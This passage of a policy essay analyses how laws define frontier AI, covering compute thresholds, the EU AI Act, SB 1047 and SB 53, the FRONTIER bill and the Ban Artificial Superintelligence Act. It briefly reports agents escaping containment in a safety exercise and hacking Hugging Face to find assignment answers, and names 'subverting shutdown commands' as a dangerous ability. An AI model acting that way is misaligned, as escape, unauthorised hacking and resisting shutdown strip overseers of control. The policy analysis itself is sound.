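No measure scores well on every criterion, and capability and compute have nearly opposite strengths. Arnold and Bernardo therefore recommend using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a complement. They still rate compute highly on tracking risk, because with the same amount of inference, a model trained with more compute tends to perform better.

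Their view that training compute is hard to circumvent is less convincing. They concede that distilled models are a serious obstacle, and a developer near the threshold can also move work into stages that don't count towards it. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* includes the warning that a threshold may encourage developers to optimise their models to fall below it. It also reports the objection that misinformation, bias and privacy violations occur in models of every size. That is a good reason not to use a compute threshold in a law about bias, but it matters less for the US laws on frontier models, which are about catastrophes.

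### Capability relative to other models

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Center for Data Innovation favours definitions that evolve in this way because they keep the law focused on a small number of models.

The Act does not specify how many models count as the most advanced. If it means the best three, the definition excludes the fourth-best model even if it trails by a single point. A relative definition also stops covering older models as newer ones overtake them, although a model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous once a better one exists.

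When the Commission itself decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it considers seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, including the number of parameters, benchmark results, the number of registered users, and the quality or size of the data set. Good data curation could therefore count towards designation, though only as one factor among several.

An early version of California's SB 1047, which the state Senate passed in May 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10²⁶ model from 2024. Unlike most capability tests, developers can apply this one before training, because it requires only a forecast.

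The forecast depends on how fast methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the equivalent of 10²⁶ operations in 2024 is 10²⁶ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If it falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, the equivalent is 5.9 × 10²⁵. A developer planning to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered at the first rate but not the second, and could find credible evidence for either rate. Legislators later replaced this test, which widened the bill's coverage, with one that narrowed it by requiring that training cost more than $100 million.

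A definition can also depend on how well regulators understand a model. The US Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical as new if it is not on an official list, and companies need a licence to manufacture new chemicals. A similar AI law would cover each new kind of model until regulators were familiar with it. LawAI compares this to the treatment of generic drugs, which get a less rigorous review if their makers can show that they are similar enough to an approved drug.

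Someone would have to decide when two models are similar, and training methods would be an obvious thing to compare. If a model has the same architecture, optimiser and data as one that has passed its tests, the two will probably behave similarly. But small differences can matter, as Moonshot found when it removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

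The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the Senate as S. 5493, would use an AI's capability to decide whether people may build it. Its sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, they described an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams. Both versions also include AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

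The later description is narrower. A model that only matches human performance no longer qualifies, and "most domains" means more than half of them, whereas "a broad range" might mean ten. The later description also drops the phrase about easy modification, which would have caused much argument because a developer can't know every modification that someone else might find easy.

Neither description identifies the people to compare the AI with. Suppose officials list 60 fields, and a model outperforms the average worker in 45 of them and the best human expert in 10. The model is superintelligent when compared with average workers but well short of it when compared with the best experts. The result also depends on how the officials define the fields, since they could count mathematics as one field or as twelve.

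The bill's other prohibition is likely to have more immediate effects. Reason reports that it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, starting with the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns hacking into computers. An earlier press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of the dangerous abilities the ban would cover.

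Reason objects that today's models already have some of these characteristics. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether doubling the rate "greatly" accelerates research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) provides similar evidence on hacking, reporting that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

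The sponsors appear to have covered current models deliberately. In their September press release, which came before this criticism and was reprinted in Orlando Advocate, they wrote that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities other than superintelligence, and that models can already automate research to build smarter AI.

The new federal department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors seem to expect companies to alter existing models and keep using them. This would be difficult in practice, because the ability to automate research consists of ordinary skills, such as programming and reading papers. Moonshot's experience suggests that removing even one specialised skill is hard, and removing general programming ability would also leave a developer with little to sell.

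A narrower definition comes from Anthropic, which describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", according to Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). A model that writes most of the training code under an engineer's direction would meet the bill's definition but not Anthropic's. In the same interview, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asks how anyone would know that a successor is "better", and suggests that each AI might refine the meaning of the word as it goes. A ban on AI that builds better AI would therefore need its own fixed measure of improvement.

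The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress sitting in September. The bill's wording may still matter in the next Congress. Reason reports that when an interviewer asked Casar how his narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would work, he pointed to Sanders' bill.

### The size of the developer

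Under both California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, financial thresholds determine how heavy a developer's duties are, but only developers that also pass the compute threshold have any duties. SB 53's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER bill measures both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, so its $50 million threshold appears to be a three-year total. If so, a company earning $20 million a year would pass the bill's revenue test but fall far below California's.

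The bill adds up the money of a company and its affiliates, which prevents a developer from splitting itself into smaller firms to stay below the limits. It also requires a new calculation on the first day of each month. Its definition of AI spending includes "security, or evaluation", so spending more on safety testing brings a company closer to the limits that trigger heavier duties. Few developers would cut testing for that reason, since training costs so much more, but Congress could easily exclude such spending.

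A law could go further and drop the test for models, and instead supervise AI developers as companies. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers this way, partly because financial products change too quickly for rules about each one. A supervisor with access to a whole company could ask about an unreleased architecture or a new way of selecting data without the law having to define either term. The supervisor could also look at internal use and at experiments too small to pass any compute threshold, and would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

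The argument against defining coverage by company size is that size is a poor guide to what a company's models can do. A small firm that distils a powerful model would escape a law based on size alone. Arnold and Bernardo argue that the particular challenges of foundation models come from the models themselves, and that the companies making them vary considerably. In April 2025 they preferred compute to developer size because they thought compute came closest to a clear, measurable and verifiable test that correlates with risk.

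Such a law could also cover companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Without its compute condition, the FRONTIER bill's test for very large developers would include a carmaker with $100 billion in revenue that had spent $10 billion on self-driving software. To exclude it, legislators would have to specify which kind of AI spending counts, which would again require them to define either models or methods.

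### Who can change a definition

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. The main texts give this power to very different bodies.

| Text | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| California SB 53 | State legislature | Either | New statute, after annual recommendations from the Department of Technology |
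| FRONTIER bill | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Regulation, at least 180 days before it takes effect |
| MIRI draft agreement | Technical body | Either | Urgent changes lapse after 30 days unless approved |

A delegated act is a binding measure that changes details of an EU law without a new vote on the whole law. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to use one. The Act also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, so the Commission can respond to a new method even if compute has become a poor guide.

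California's arrangement is weaker because a recommendation changes nothing until legislators act on it. This arrangement gives legislators more control and developers more warning, but a threshold could stay out of date for years if the legislature had other priorities.

The FRONTIER bill's official must review the thresholds at least every two years and set them at the level that best separates dangerous models from the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But the bill only lets the official "increase" them. More efficient algorithms make models dangerous at lower levels of compute, so the main development the official must consider is usually a reason to lower the thresholds, which would require Congress to pass a new law.

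Allowing an official to raise the threshold but not lower it makes sense if the main worry was covering too many companies. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, a doubling about every 13 months. An official who could never raise the threshold would eventually have to oversee hundreds of models.

Whether the compute threshold should go up or down depends on the purpose of the law. If the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, and compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold of 10²⁶ in 2027 would need to rise to about 1.25 × 10²⁸ by 2030. If it is meant to cover a fixed level of danger, and methods improve threefold a year, the threshold would need to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The first figure is more than 3,000 times the second, so an official would have almost no guidance if the law didn't state its purpose.

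Scher and colleagues have the second aim, and they designed their draft to allow quick changes. The Executive Council that governs the agreement starts with only the United States and China as members, because fewer parties can agree on changes faster. The 30-day limit on urgent changes lets the technical body respond to a sudden breakthrough without giving it final authority. The disadvantage is that a company could start a lawful training run and find that the limit on training had changed before the run finished.

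### Limits on US agencies

Even an agency with full power to update a definition may be slow to do so. Under US federal law, it must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that the whole process takes several months to several years. White House review of economically important rules usually adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with a rule on chip sales to China in October 2023, and Congress can shorten the process by statute.

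Courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything above one horsepower was not small. A court upheld the definition in 2011 because the statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, a court would now choose the better reading itself, unless Congress had told the agency to define the term.

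Under the major questions doctrine, courts also want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. LawAI thinks defining frontier AI could be such a matter. Suppose a statute lets an agency set "technical conditions" for frontier models, and the agency uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then someone invents an architecture that makes small models extremely capable. If the agency adds a capability test to cover them, companies could argue that Congress never clearly authorised such a large change.

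The FRONTIER bill avoids this uncertainty by stating exactly which numbers the official may change, but this also leaves the official with no power to respond to the new architecture. Congress could expressly authorise an agency to switch to another measure if compute is no longer a good indicator of danger.

Arnold and Bernardo suggest ways to make broad updating powers more acceptable. A purpose clause could limit updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a named risk, so that an agency could not use a law about catastrophes to regulate ordinary chatbots. Reviews at fixed intervals would reduce surprises. They also wrongly say that the final version of SB 1047 allowed no updates except for inflation. The bill would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, though not new dollar amounts.

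### Why criminal penalties need more precise wording

A company that misjudges a reporting duty can usually file a late report or pay a fine. Under the superintelligence bill, a person could go to prison for up to 20 years and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

In the US, a criminal law is unconstitutional if it is so vague that ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or that prosecutors can enforce it as they please. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws because the consequences of imprecision are less severe.

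*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests that the phrase "could lead to" is legally risky. In that case, the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime presented "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical case. Deciding whether a characteristic could lead to superintelligence is harder, because it requires an estimate about a system that nobody has built. The sponsors would have a partial defence, because the Court did not object to applying a risk standard to what a defendant actually did. The six listed characteristics are also more definite than the general phrase, and a court might keep them even if it rejected the rest.

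A vague law is less unfair if it punishes only people who knew they were breaking it. Reason reports that the superintelligence bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, which generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. An engineer who has read METR's estimate and then uses a coding model to speed up training might be reckless. The FRONTIER bill's prison terms for violating an emergency order apply only to wilful violations.

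A rule can gain precision by prohibiting quantities. The blog post *the problem with defining an agi* recommends following nuclear agreements, which use figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or a missile range of 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. Inspectors can measure these quantities but not a catastrophe that hasn't happened. However, the plutonium figure guides inspections and is not a legal maximum, and the missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines. Eight kilograms of plutonium will also be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, whereas 10²⁵ training operations will probably produce a more capable model by then.

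Capability tests create a particular problem in criminal law. A developer can't test a model before at least partly training it, so it might commit the offence of developing a forbidden system before it could find out that the system was forbidden. Legislators could avoid this by punishing what the developer does after a test or an official order.

### A combined clause

The following invented clause uses compute to decide who must test, a list of methods to decide what they must disclose, and test results to decide which models are covered. Lawyers would be most likely to dispute the words in bold.

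> (1) A developer must notify the Agency before using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and to generate or **select** its training data. (2) The notice must describe the model's architecture, optimiser, data curation and data generation, and any other method that **significantly** reduces the operations needed. (3) After **each stage of training**, the developer must run the Agency's published tests and make **reasonable efforts** to bring out the model's full abilities. (4) A model that reaches the published score on any test is a covered model. Any model **derived** from a covered model is also covered if it reaches the score, however little compute its training used. (5) The Agency may raise or lower the number in clause (1), and may replace the tests, to cover models with **comparable dangers** to those covered when this Act took effect. (6) A person who knowingly trains or deploys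 a covered model after receiving the Agency's written order to stop commits an offence.

The word "select" settles whether running a filter over raw text counts, a question the European Commission has left open. Developers would still ask whether they must count training the filter itself. The Agency could answer that in guidance, because few models will be close enough to the limit for the answer to matter.

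The list in paragraph (2) uses broad terms, but they only determine what a developer has to write down. The word "significantly" is a bigger problem, because a developer might use its vagueness to avoid disclosing a valuable method. A numerical threshold would help, such as a saving of at least 20% of operations compared with a well-tuned AdamW at a stated scale. A developer would then have to report the hypothetical optimiser that saved 30%, but could use it without waiting for permission.

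If a rule requires a test at "each stage of training", developers could call everything one stage. It would be safer to require a test each time the total number of operations grows by a quarter, at 1.25 × 10²⁵, then about 1.56 × 10²⁵, and so on. The developer should also test the version it plans to use or release, because a merge or a little fine-tuning can change a model's abilities with hardly any compute.

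How "reasonable efforts" is interpreted could decide whether a model is covered. If the published score is 50%, a model that solves 5% of tasks on the first attempt falls short, but it could easily reach 50% with 50 attempts per task. The Agency should therefore publish the score along with the attempts, tools and compute allowed for each task.

"Comparable dangers" in paragraph (5) refers to a fixed level of danger, so the Agency should normally use its power to lower the threshold as methods improve. Companies would probably challenge a new test by arguing that it measured a different danger. Listing the dangers in the Act would narrow that dispute.

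The offence in paragraph (6) depends on an order that names the model, so a person can know what the law forbids even if the definition of a covered model is unclear in borderline cases. The order would also have to specify whether the developer may keep training the model to remove the dangerous ability.

The hardest word is "derives". Suppose a small company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations on public web pages, some of which contain text written by a covered model, and the new model reaches the published score. The company had no duty to test it and may not know that a covered model wrote any of the text. Requiring a minimum share of the training data, as the 10% rule in US export entry 4E091 does, would protect this company but also exempt one that fine-tuned on a few thousand well-chosen answers from a covered model. Legislators could instead cover every model that reaches the score,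 whatever its origin, and start the duties of developers below the compute limit only when they learn the result of a test. This would avoid disputes about derivation, but someone would still have to find and test the small models.
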